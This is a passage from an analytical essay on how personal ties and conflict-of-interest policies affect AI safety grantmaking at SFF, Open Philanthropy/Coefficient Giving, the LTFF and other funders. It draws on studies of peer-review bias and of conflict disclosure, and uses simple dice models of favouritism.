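Some of the most detailed evidence of how personal connections affect grant decisions comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the 2021 SFF round, which allocated $9.6 million. Mowshowitz afterwards listed ten things that would help an applicant get money, while making clear that they weren't what he would want applicants to do. One was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest.

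People with connections had an advantage partly because they knew to apply and knew what recommenders were looking for. Recommenders who knew an applicant, or trusted someone who did, could also skip hours of checks they didn't have time for. They gave applicants with credible links to effective altruism the benefit of the doubt because they expected them to behave in familiar ways.

The recommenders relied heavily on impressions formed before the round. Mowshowitz thought some six- and seven-figure grants received very little investigation. A vague remark that someone might not be competent could do an applicant serious damage.

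Mowshowitz's account of Ought, a nonprofit that built AI tools for researchers, shows how personal ties could affect grant recommendations. Mowshowitz first thought Ought's work was doing harm. Other recommenders were more positive, and much of their support seemed to come from knowing Ought's staff, whom Mowshowitz didn't know. After further discussion, Mowshowitz decided Ought was probably worth funding and stopped trying to prevent a grant, but wasn't enthusiastic enough to recommend one. The others may have had good reason to trust the staff, but a recommender who hadn't met them had no quick way to check whether that trust was justified.

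Closeness could also cost an applicant money. Whenever a recommender declared a conflict of interest, the recommenders voted on it. They barred Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone. He wasn't sure this was necessary and believed it had cost Lightcone a decent amount. In SFF's system, an applicant's grant depends mainly on its most enthusiastic recommenders, so losing one friendly recommender can greatly reduce the grant. An applicant would do best if several recommenders knew it well but none were close enough to be recused.

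*SFF is very suboptimal*, a more recent account by a recommender in the 2026 round, is mainly about software and workload, but it suggests why acquaintance could still matter. The recommender didn't read any application in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Most had never done the job before, and by default they lacked the information about applicants that professional grantmakers have. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the complaints.

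The head of the organisation that runs SFF replied that recommenders had divided up the applications and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200. Even so, a recommender with no file on an applicant's earlier work will probably use what they already know. If they shared an office with the applicant last year, they may know that a project failed, or only that the applicant is likeable. SFF's changing panels at least make it harder for one friendship to influence grants year after year.

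### What nobody has counted

No public dataset shows how many AI safety grants involve a personal tie between the grantmaker and the grantee. Researchers could once have assembled part of one from Open Philanthropy's public grant descriptions, which included relationship disclosures. In August 2017, five months after it announced the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It said some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant.

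Other records are also incomplete. Three of the six recommenders in the 2021 SFF round chose anonymity, so outsiders can't check their connections to the applicants. Manifund publishes the names of its regrantors, so a researcher could compare their former jobs and co-authors with those of the people they funded, though this would still miss most friendships.

The known cases don't show how common these ties are, because they come from organisations that chose to disclose them and from critics who went looking for them. METR may seem more entangled than other evaluators partly because it has written about the subject. Critics would have much less to quote from an organisation that had just as many ties but had made no public statement about them.

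Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a tie. In an online exchange about METR's hiring, someone involved in recruiting there estimated that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety. A reader replied that they recognized about half the names on the staff list from four to eight years around the field. Both could be right, because a study that counted only former employers would find far fewer ties among METR's staff than one that counted acquaintances.

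A count of grants alone would reveal little about favouritism. Finding that 40 of 100 successful applicants knew their grantmaker would be much weaker evidence of it if 40 of 100 rejected applicants did too. Funders rarely publish the names of people they reject, so only the funders could make that comparison.

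## Do personal ties make grant decisions better or worse?

A grantmaker who is close to an applicant often knows more about them than a stranger would, but finds it harder to turn them down. The relationship improves the decision if the extra knowledge outweighs the partiality.

### When a partial judge picks better projects

The score that a judge gives a project has three parts:

score = true quality + noise + favour

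*Noise* is random error that shrinks as the judge learns more about the project. *Favour* is whatever the judge adds, knowingly or not, because of who the applicant is. It can be negative, for instance if the applicant is a rival.

Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects, one run by the judge's friend and the other by a stranger, and the quality of each is set by rolling a die. The chosen projects would average 4.47 if the judge always picked the better one and 3.5 if the judge tossed a coin. A neutral judge who knows little about either project might be able to tell which is better in half of cases and guess in the rest, which would give an average of 3.99.

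A judge who is friends with one of the two applicants knows more than an impartial judge, but adds points to the friend's score and picks the friend in a tie. The table shows the average quality of the winning projects in two cases. In the first, the judge knows the true quality of both projects. In the second, the judge knows the true quality of only the friend's project and treats the stranger's as average.

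| Points added for the friend | Judge knows both projects | Judge knows only the friend's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.33 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 4.11 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.50 |

A judge who knows both projects can add two points for a friend and still beat the neutral judge's 3.99. The favour does little harm because this judge chooses wrongly only when the stranger's project is better by one or two points. A judge who knows only the friend's project and adds the same two points does worse than the neutral judge. The stranger then wins only when the friend's project is a 1, however good or bad the stranger's project is.

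Strangers do badly in both cases. With two points of favour, they win one time in six, compared with half the time under the neutral judge. Even a judge who knows both projects turns down 60 percent of the strangers whose projects are better. A judge can therefore be quite unfair to strangers and still choose better projects, on average, than a fair judge who knows less.

### Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health

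At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications. Danielle Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) used almost 100,000 of these applications to measure the effects of reviewers' information and favouritism separately.

Li, an economist, counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, partly because they typically assess eight to ten applications in detail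 instead of one or two. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific records, so there is little reason to expect the applicants that permanent members cite to be better.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. NIH applicants often propose work that is so far along that they publish it even without the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the applicants published soon after the review, before the money could have affected the work, and counted the citations those papers received.

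The committees favoured applicants who were close to permanent members. On average, 21.4 percent of applications won a grant, and each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance by 0.7 percentage points. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to favour. To gain as much on merit, an applicant would have needed a project whose quality was higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely projects vary.

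But the committees were also better at judging the work of applicants whom a permanent member had cited. When at least one permanent member had cited the applicant, research that would go on to earn 100 more citations was 1.1 percentage points more likely to win a grant, compared with 0.7 points when none had. A weak applicant could therefore be worse off for being close to a reviewer who recognised the weakness.

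Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. Only 2.7 percent of decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer papers and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li cautiously concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

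The gain from closeness was small compared with the differences between committees. At the median committee, a project one standard deviation better was 6.3 percent more likely to win a grant. That advantage would have fallen to 4.7 percent if the committee had ignored closeness. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better projects were less likely to win. Li suggested that some of these committees might have been pursuing other goals, such as helping new researchers.

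Ideally, a funder would use reviewers' knowledge without their favouritism. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said this was much harder than it sounds. If a funder knew that a reviewer always added two points for a friend, it could subtract them, but reviewers may not realise they do this.

The ties in this study were also intellectual. NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. Li's results are good evidence for using reviewers who know an applicant's research, but they don't show that a funder gains by letting an applicant's friends decide.

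### Personal ties in Sweden and Switzerland

Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, found a much larger advantage from ties that were probably more personal. They examined the scores of all 114 applicants for 20 research fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. The council had refused to release the scores, but a court ruled that they were public documents.

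Reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold compared these ratings with the applicants' publications, giving more weight to papers in more widely cited journals. Applicants with a link to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with equally strong publications. An applicant without such a link needed nearly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. Being a man raised the score by almost the same amount. The council ranked applicants by multiplying the competence score by two other scores, so an extra 0.22 points would have raised a typical total by nearly a tenth.

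The council's rules didn't allow committee members with these links to score the applicants, so the advantage came from their colleagues' scores. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the colleagues were compensating for the absent member. That is plausible, but the colleagues might also have known something good about the applicant that a list of papers didn't show. The study can't rule this out because it measured what applicants had published before the decision, not what they achieved afterwards. The estimate also rests on only about 14 applicants with links, and the true advantage could have been anywhere from less than half the estimate to one and a half times it.

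When other researchers later repeated the analysis with new applications to the council, women and men with links to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15 percent of the score. The bias against women had disappeared, and women now scored about 10 percent higher than comparable men. Since the advantage from links persisted, the original finding is unlikely to have been a fluke of one year's applicants, but the new analysis still doesn't show whether applicants with links deserved their higher scores.

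The Swiss National Science Foundation used to let applicants suggest their own reviewers. Its staff checked that these people hadn't recently published with the applicant and didn't work at the same institution. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins et al., 2020) analysed 38,250 reviews of 12,294 applications submitted between 2009 and 2016. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers suggested by applicants gave scores about half a point higher than other reviewers did. The gap was still 0.49 points after adjustment for differences such as research field and the applicant's age and institution. An application typically had three reviews, so replacing one ordinary reviewer with one suggested by the applicant would raise the average by about 0.16 points.

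Severin and colleagues gave two possible explanations. The foundation's checks might have missed some conflicts of interest, or the applicants might have suggested people who knew the field better and could see the value of the work. The foundation thought bias was more likely and stopped taking suggestions in 2016. That was a reasonable guess, since applicants have a reason to name people who like their work. But the study didn't examine who won grants or how the projects turned out, so it couldn't test whether the guess was right, as Li's method might have done.

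Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* (Müller, Okasa and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 1.3 million sentences, classified by software, from later reviews at the same foundation, but it covers gender and academic discipline, not personal ties. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) collects the published randomised experiments on peer review and notes how little research has tested cause and effect.

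### Open Philanthropy's case for well-connected staff

In April 2016, a year before the OpenAI grant, Holden Karnofsky explained in "Hits-based giving", a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, why the organisation wouldn't put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He argued that a few enormous successes probably account for much of the good that philanthropy does. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support projects that were more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough.

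Karnofsky expected the best of these projects to look unpromising to most people. Recognising them would take deep knowledge of the field and the people in it, so Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with strong connections. Some of those specialists would inevitably be friends with the best advisers and potential grantees. Karnofsky himself had become friends with people who shared his interest in doing as much good as possible, and lived with some of them. If he had required friends to stay out of Open Philanthropy's decisions and not ask it for money, he would have lost the advice of some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

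Karnofsky accepted that personal ties greatly increased the risk of poor judgement, and listed five safeguards. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best arguments against a grant, try to understand the most important issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their views, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Even with these safeguards, Open Philanthropy might still make a grant that many of its staff's friends strongly supported and few other people found interesting. He thought that refusing all such grants would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

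If a few projects matter far more than the rest, missing one would be an equally serious loss whether the funder rejected it to avoid favouring a friend or overlooked it because its founder was a stranger. The argument for funding friends therefore depends on friends being an unusually good source of great projects. Most people think well of their friends' ideas, so a funder could believe this without good evidence. Karnofsky had some basis for believing it, since he had sought out people whose reasoning he respected, but that could also have made it harder for him to notice mistakes they all shared.

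Accepting a high failure rate also makes favouritism difficult to detect. If one grantmaker funds projects that each have a 10 percent chance of success, and another funds friends' projects that each have a 2 percent chance, the first will still see ten failures in a row about 35 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the second. Ten failed grants alone are therefore only weak evidence of favouritism.

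The 2016 post also set a long-term goal of letting the best-informed person largely decide the grants in each cause, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. This makes good use of what that person knows, but it relaxes the checks on the people with the most friends in the field.

The November 2025 rewrite of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* doesn't include the passage about friends and conflicts of interest. It still describes "high-trust relationships" with the best-informed people in a field, and says that the staff closest to the work largely shape the grants. It also says that Coefficient won't fund a project without being sure what success would look like. This requirement should make it somewhat harder to pass off a friend's vague idea as a bold bet.

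### Blind spots, outsiders and criticism

Friends often make the same mistakes because they've read the same things and talked to the same people. If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they all formed their opinion in the same conversations, asking five is no better than asking one. For example, a circle of people who expect very powerful AI within three years might all undervalue a ten-year research programme. Karnofsky's promise to look for opposing views was meant to deal with this, but the circle's members still decide which opposing views are worth hearing.

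Favouritism can also change who applies. Li's estimate covers only scientists who applied, so it leaves out anyone who had already given up on applying. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li pointed out that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Li also told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might never enter a field that looked like a private club.

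If strangers notice that they rarely win and stop applying, the loss could easily outweigh what a funder gains from a well-informed judge. In the dice example, a judge who knew both projects and added two points for a friend still picked winners averaging 4.11. If the stranger doesn't apply, the friend wins by default and the average falls to 3.5, well below the neutral judge's average. A funder that mostly finds its own grantees, as Coefficient does, may also never evaluate a researcher whom nobody there has heard of, except through an open call.

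Friendship may also discourage criticism of the funder. Grantees are often best placed to notice a funder's mistakes, because they see how it handles their own grant and can compare it with other funders. A grantee who complains in public risks losing the next grant and, if the grantmaker is a friend, also risks damaging the friendship and perhaps relations with mutual friends. In private, friendship may make criticism easier. Someone might tell a friend over lunch that a grant programme is badly run, but never write it on a feedback form. However, that friend may be the person who runs the programme, and other donors are unlikely to hear the criticism. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

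### One grantmaker instead of a committee

In Li's study, about 30 reviewers attended a typical NIH meeting. Up to three of them assessed each application in detail, and those present then scored the stronger ones in an anonymous vote. One reviewer's favouritism towards an applicant therefore had only a limited effect on the average score. An AI safety grant often depends on a single grant investigator, so that person's knowledge and favouritism both matter much more.

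A committee also knows more applicants than a single grantmaker does. On average, two reviewers at an NIH meeting had cited a given applicant, so an applicant unfamiliar to most of the reviewers was often familiar to at least one. A single grantmaker is more like the judge who knows only the friend's project, and it took less favouritism to make that judge do worse than a neutral one.

NIH applicants compete with one another, whereas a safety grantmaker often compares a single project with a minimum standard, and favour does more harm there. Suppose the friend's project is again a roll of the die, and the money could otherwise pay for something worth 4.5. A well-informed neutral judge would fund only a 5 or a 6, an average of 5.5. A judge with two points of favour would also fund a 3 or a 4, which would lower the average to 4.5, so the funder would gain nothing from the judge's knowledge.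 With three points, the average would fall to 4, and the funder would do better to spend the money elsewhere. Li's mathematical model also implies that a committee should disregard a reviewer whose bias is too large, but an approver can do this only if they have some idea how large the bias is.

Inside knowledge may also be worth more in AI safety than at the NIH. An NIH reviewer who has never cited an applicant is still a biomedical scientist and can usually follow the proposal, while a generalist is less likely to follow a technical safety proposal. Published work is also a poorer guide in AI safety, because the field is young and many applicants have a short record. A former colleague's knowledge of how an applicant works might be the best evidence available.

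Li's results therefore support hiring grantmakers who know the research well, probably even more so in a field with so few experts. They offer much less support for letting a close friend or housemate decide on a grant, because the NIH had already excluded people with much weaker ties than that. The Swedish studies are closer to that situation. They found that applicants with links to reviewers had a substantial advantage, and found no evidence that those applicants went on to do better work. A funder can get most of what a friend knows by asking the friend for information and having someone else weigh it, though the applicant will still receive some favour, as apparently happened in Sweden.

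Coefficient could test some of this on its own grants. It has years of forecasts about what grantees would achieve, and presumably still has some internal records of which investigators had ties to which grantees. If investigators know more about grantees they have ties to, their forecasts should better distinguish the goals those grantees met from the ones they missed. Favouritism should make the forecasts too optimistic. Someone other than the investigator would have to score the outcomes.

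## What do conflict-of-interest policies require, and do they work?

Coefficient Giving requires each of its investigators to keep a list of their ties, so it should have records of them. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the public summary of a longer internal document, covers perceived as well as actual conflicts between private interests and official duties. An investigator therefore has to declare a close friendship even if they feel sure they can treat the friend fairly.

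### Coefficient Giving's procedure

Coefficient's investigators list any relationships and financial interests that might overlap with the grants they work on. They must update the list at least once a year, and Coefficient encourages them to add new ties as they arise. Coefficient's lawyers review the list, consult senior staff and sometimes the investigator, and recommend what to do about each conflict.

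The mildest measure is to tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict. The lawyers can also ask for an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, or for the investigator to withdraw. They choose based on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the approvers know about the conflict and any steps the lawyers required.

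Under the public summary, no relationship, not even marriage, automatically leads to recusal, though the internal policy may be stricter. A friendship that might lead to an investigator's recusal in a field with many experts might lead only to a note to the approver in a field with few, such as AI safety. A typical grant now needs sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, so the approver and the investigator's manager might be the only people who see that note.

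Coefficient encourages its staff to disclose too much rather than too little. It promises never to hold an unnecessary disclosure against anyone, and it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. But the policy summary doesn't define a close friend, so investigators have to decide for themselves which friendships to disclose.

The summary that Open Philanthropy had online in 2025, before it changed its name to Coefficient, described much the same process. It also gave examples of conflicts, such as an investigator handling a grant to a friend or romantic partner. The version online in 2026 leaves out the examples and adds a section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from joining them, especially the boards of grantees and potential grantees.

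A grantmaker who sits on a grantee's board owes the grantee confidentiality and a *duty of loyalty*, which means putting its interests first. If the grantmaker learns that the grantee's director is about to resign, Coefficient would want to know before renewing the grant, but the grantmaker might have to keep quiet. Coefficient still allows board service under certain conditions, but it suggests that staff consider giving the organisation detailed feedback instead, or becoming board observers, who typically attend meetings without a vote. In 2017, by contrast, a board seat was a large part of the reason for the OpenAI grant.

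*COI policies for grantmakers*, a July 2023 guide for funders connected with effective altruism, lists board membership among the ties a policy should consider. A commenter objected that a funder who gives a project a lot of money can reasonably want some control over it. The reply was that this is fine when the funder deliberately takes a board seat, but that a grantmaker may already be on a charity's board when the charity first applies. In that case, the grantmaker has a loyalty to the applicant that the funder didn't choose.

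### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

The LTFF tried to be much more specific. Habryka (2020) published a first draft of a policy for comment in *Request for Feedback*. It was meant to supplement a general policy, also still in draft, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. CEA's policy dealt mainly with fund managers' own organisations, including any that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Managers had to stay out of decisions on grants to these organisations, unless they wanted to argue against the grant.

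Habryka's draft had three tiers. Managers had to tell one another about some conflicts, the fund had to publish others when it made the grant, and the most serious ones ruled out the grant or required the manager not to vote. The draft set these thresholds:

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Grounds for recusal |
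| Close relative | Grounds for recusal |
| Partner in a substantial relationship that ended over a year ago | Publish if the manager isn't recused and the fund makes the grant |
| Housemate | Publish on the same terms |
| Very close friend or partner works for the applicant or gets money from it | Publish on the same terms |
| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month over the past year | Disclose, at least to the other managers |
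| Collaborator on a project involving at least $10,000 or over 50 hours of work | Disclose, at least to the other managers |
| Friend, with no shared home or romantic involvement | Nothing required |

A relationship might count as "substantial" if it had lasted more than two weeks or three dates. Some commenters thought this was far too little to justify publishing anything about someone's private life.

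The draft also listed softer reasons to consider disclosure. A manager might have quarrelled with the applicant online, owe them a favour, run a competing project, or expect to find it unusually hard to turn them down. Some of these would bias a manager against an applicant. But Habryka planned to write conflict statements only for successful applications, because the LTFF didn't publish its rejections. Donors would therefore not have learned about a manager who blocked a rival's application. Habryka acknowledged that this left many decisions without accountability.

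Readers also argued about how explicit the wording should be. One imagined a cautious donor finding references in the fine print to drug use and to the partners of people's partners. Another pointed out that other funders' staff might have the same ties but call them "important social relationships", which would make the LTFF wrongly look unusual. Habryka replied that vague policies had failed in practice. He said that more than half of the concrete conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' general policies had done almost nothing about them.

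### What became of the draft, and what other funders require

The LTFF does not seem to have adopted the draft. The 2023 guide still listed it as one, next to a separate, provisional policy from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and several other funds. The EA Funds policy reversed the draft's two main choices. By default, managers with a potential conflict, including one from a close friendship or a shared home, would take no part in the discussion or the vote, and would give up access to the evaluation document so that their colleagues could write freely. The policy did not require anyone to publish a conflict or a recusal. A manager had to tell only the fund's chair, and didn't have to say what kind of relationship it was.

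EA Funds also runs the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It has apparently published no conflict rule specifically for that fund, so its general policy presumably applies. The new fund has a full-time team, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, so it should be easier for someone else to investigate an application when a colleague has to step aside.

At SFF, the recommenders in each round vote on one another's declared conflicts and can limit a colleague to answering questions about the applicant. SFF does not appear to have published thresholds like the LTFF's, so each panel may have to decide for itself which relationships are close enough to justify limiting a recommender's role.

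SFF has also begun to ask some of its past grantees about new grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) reports that Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out SFF's grants, invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposals. Nine took part, five of them anonymously. They work in the same field as the applicants, so they know the work well but may also be competing with the applicants for money. Applicants can't check whether a rival is among the five anonymous organisations. The panel's opinions aren't binding, and recommenders typically see only the number of positive and negative opinions. The company has not published a rule on when a panel member must abstain.

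Manifund regrantors' public explanations of their grants often include a heading for conflicts of interest, but Manifund has apparently published no general rule on when a regrantor must step aside. Ties are likely, since many of its 2025 regrantors started out as Manifund grantees, according to *Manifund 2025 regrants*. The 2023 guide quotes the rules of another, unnamed programme, which let people propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves. The programme promised to screen such proposals more carefully, and the main conflict it considered insurmountable was a grant to a romantic partner.

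Most of these rules concern relationships with applicants, but evaluators can have other private interests. *Lightcone Commons* pays its evaluators 2 percent of the funding directed through them, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This gives evaluators a reason to please the funders, who decide how much money each evaluator directs. The fee doesn't give them a reason to favour a friend, because it is the same whichever project gets the money.

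### A specialist who lives with an applicant

Suppose a fund has only one manager who understands alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and that this specialist shares a house with someone who applies for a grant to do it. The policies lead to quite different results:

| Policy | What the specialist may do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF draft | Investigate and vote | That they share a house, if the fund makes the grant |
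| EA Funds' provisional policy | By default, only give information or an opinion | Nothing, unless the fund or manager chooses to publish it |
| Coefficient Giving | Whatever the lawyers and managers allow | Nothing by default |
| SFF | Take full part, or only answer questions, depending on the panel's vote | Usually nothing |
| A strict rule | Nothing | Not necessarily anything |

EA Funds had considered almost exactly this case. It would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If the others were too busy or had poor judgement, it would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involving its executive director or trustees, and might then make the grant anyway. The fund would therefore relax its strict default when it most needed the specialist.

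Household size complicates even the housemate rule. One commenter on the LTFF draft had lived in houses with 18 or more people and barely knew many of them. They suggested treating small and large households differently, perhaps with a cutoff at around seven people.

The best policy for the fund depends on how much the specialist favours the housemate. In the earlier die example, the fund could otherwise spend the money on something worth 4.5. A perfectly fair specialist would gain the fund an average of 0.33 points per application, and one who added a single point for the housemate would gain it 0.25. Adding two points would cancel out the benefit of the specialist's knowledge, and adding three would leave the fund worse off.

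If the specialist had to leave, the other managers would know only that an average project is worth 3.5, so they would reject every project and the gain would be zero. A strict rule therefore leaves the fund worse off on average if the specialist's favouritism is less than two points, better off if it is more, and no different if it is exactly two.

The fund could do better by asking the specialist for a score and letting a colleague correct it. If the specialist adds two points and the colleague takes off one, the fund still gains 0.25, three-quarters of what it would gain with a perfectly fair specialist. But if the specialist expects the correction and adds three points instead of two, the gain disappears.

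### The argument over recusal

The first critic of the LTFF's draft policy thought that close friends and active collaborators of an applicant should always be recused. Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Request for Feedback*, writing that usually only one or two of the fund's managers had enough background to assess a particular grant, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicant. In his experience, people who were recused stopped arguing for a grant, which made the grant much less likely to happen.

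Several critics replied that recused managers could still tell their colleagues what they knew. Those colleagues would then have to investigate the grant more thoroughly themselves, which Habryka also wanted. One critic added that recusal would be less awkward for managers, whose friends would worry less about being judged by them.

Habryka doubted that information would pass so easily between part-time managers, who could spend no more than an hour together on each grant. He expected them either to reject some of the best applications or to take the recused person's word for it. In the second case, their votes would reflect their trust in their colleague, and outsiders would find it harder to tell who had really made the decision. He also thought frequent recusals would discourage grantmakers from getting to know promising projects, because a project could then lose its best-informed supporter.

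Habryka's alternative was to put more effort into evaluating grants with a conflict. If the only managers who strongly favoured a grant had weak conflicts, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence, but usually still counted their votes. In at least one earlier case, a manager with a tie to the grantee wrote the public explanation of the grant, and Habryka added a second assessment. Any manager could also veto a grant, but one critic thought this safeguard was too fragile because it worked only if the other managers were paying attention.

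If the other managers could only trust the specialist, as Habryka feared, letting the specialist vote would make it clearer who was responsible but wouldn't help the others understand the project. His argument is much stronger against rules that silence the specialist completely. The LTFF could ask the specialist for a written assessment and have an outside expert check it, which would keep most of the information without giving the specialist a vote. The LTFF was short of time, but it could spare enough to do this for a large grant.

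Another commenter argued that people can judge their friends, because chief executives often work closely with a few senior staff for years, become friends with them, and still fire them when necessary. Some do, but they usually see the results of keeping a weak colleague and suffer for it themselves, whereas a grantmaker who funds a friend's weak project may never learn that it was weak.

The critics also wanted the LTFF to be stricter than Open Philanthropy, although Habryka had cited Open Philanthropy's reluctance to recuse people as a precedent. One critic compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, because it mainly advised a handful of donors who could ask for private details and had considerable influence over it. The same critic compared the LTFF to a public company, because its donors depended on what it published. Habryka agreed that the LTFF's donors needed to know about conflicts,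 which was why his draft relied on publishing them.

One commenter proposed a "pub test", judging a decision by whether the customers of an average pub would think it looked legitimate or fishy. The Australian Public Service has a procedure that might pass. Officials report any real or apparent conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a private record in case someone later raises a concern. Others suggested a small outside board for difficult cases. Habryka was open to this, but worried about boards whose members had little time and no real stake in the outcome.

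Recusal would also have caused practical problems in such a small group. Habryka expected that if friendship were enough to exclude a manager, often only one person would be left to vote. One critic wanted at least two people to make every decision, and the LTFF to make sure that applicants didn't lose their chance of a grant by knowing several managers. The critic suggested recruiting more managers who were socially distant from the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was the only manager living there. Even so, the managers evidently knew many of the same people.

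### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing conflicts

Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* cites the privacy of staff and grantees and a change in the organisation's views on what information was important to share. Investigators still had to tell the people who approved grants about any relevant relationship, and Open Philanthropy could still publish a disclosure that would help other donors.

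The privacy reasons are substantial, because a disclosure about an investigator also reveals something about the grantee, who may not be able to refuse it without giving up the money. In the LTFF discussion, one commenter warned that some people might not apply if a grant could lead to their past relationships being published online, and that others might feel pressured to agree and later regret it. The LTFF could reduce this harm by showing grantees its explanations before publication. A grantee who objected could ask it to change the text or to vote again without the manager concerned.

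The critic who made the comparison with companies thought Open Philanthropy's decision was a mistake. Open Philanthropy had said it was publishing fewer details in general, partly because the issues were complicated and hostile readers might misuse the information. The critic didn't see how these reasons applied to conflicts of interest, and now trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, having to assume a substantial chance that any given grant was unfairly biased.

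Since the change, readers have had no way to tell a grant with no conflict from one whose conflict Open Philanthropy kept private. This is unfair to investigators who have no ties to their grantees, because readers may suspect them anyway. The old disclosures also let other funders who treated a grant as a sign of quality give it less weight when there was a conflict.

The comparison with a private company fits less well now that Coefficient advises many more donors. It also publishes suggestions for small donors. A major donor may be able to ask whether the staff member who recommended a charity used to work there, but someone who gives $500 after reading a public list probably can't.

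### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Both of these funders relied heavily on disclosure, the LTFF to the public and Open Philanthropy to the people approving a grant. Experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a series of jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other students, who could examine the jars more closely and knew that each contained between $10 and $30.

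The estimators earned more for accurate answers. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The others earned more when the estimators guessed high. In half of these cases, the estimators knew how their advisers were paid.

Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure made their estimates less accurate and reduced their earnings, while their advisers earned more.

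Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, like the specialist who adds a third point for a housemate. They suggested that others felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. A grant investigator who has declared a friendship might likewise feel that fairness is now the approver's job.

The experiment is a limited guide to grantmaking. The students were strangers with no reputation to protect, and their conflict was financial. An investigator has to work with the same approver again and may want to give good advice. The approver can also ask questions or send the proposal to someone else, while the estimators could only guess how much to discount the advice.

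Later experiments suggest that the result depends on how people disclose a conflict. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries on the advice of someone who would benefit if they picked the worse one. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because both sides now knew that refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. This pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

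This counts against one detail of Coefficient's procedure. Investigators must make sure that approvers know about their conflicts, so an approver may hear about a friendship from the person who wants the friend to get the grant. Saying no could then feel like accusing the investigator. The approver would probably feel less pressure if the lawyers disclosed the conflict directly and the investigator weren't present for the decision.

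Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that gave them a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice as a result. A grantmaker can similarly refuse a paid consultancy or a board seat. They can't undo a long friendship, but they can ask a colleague to take the case. The 2023 guide also recommends that grantmakers not date anyone they have funded, at least until some time has passed and the funding relationship no longer matters.

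The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on professional norms. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers were expected to put the client first, as in medicine. Grantmakers usually see themselves as responsible for doing good with a donor's money, so they may respond more like doctors than like the students in the jar experiment. But a grantmaker who is convinced that a friend's project is excellent can favour it without feeling that this conflicts with their duty.

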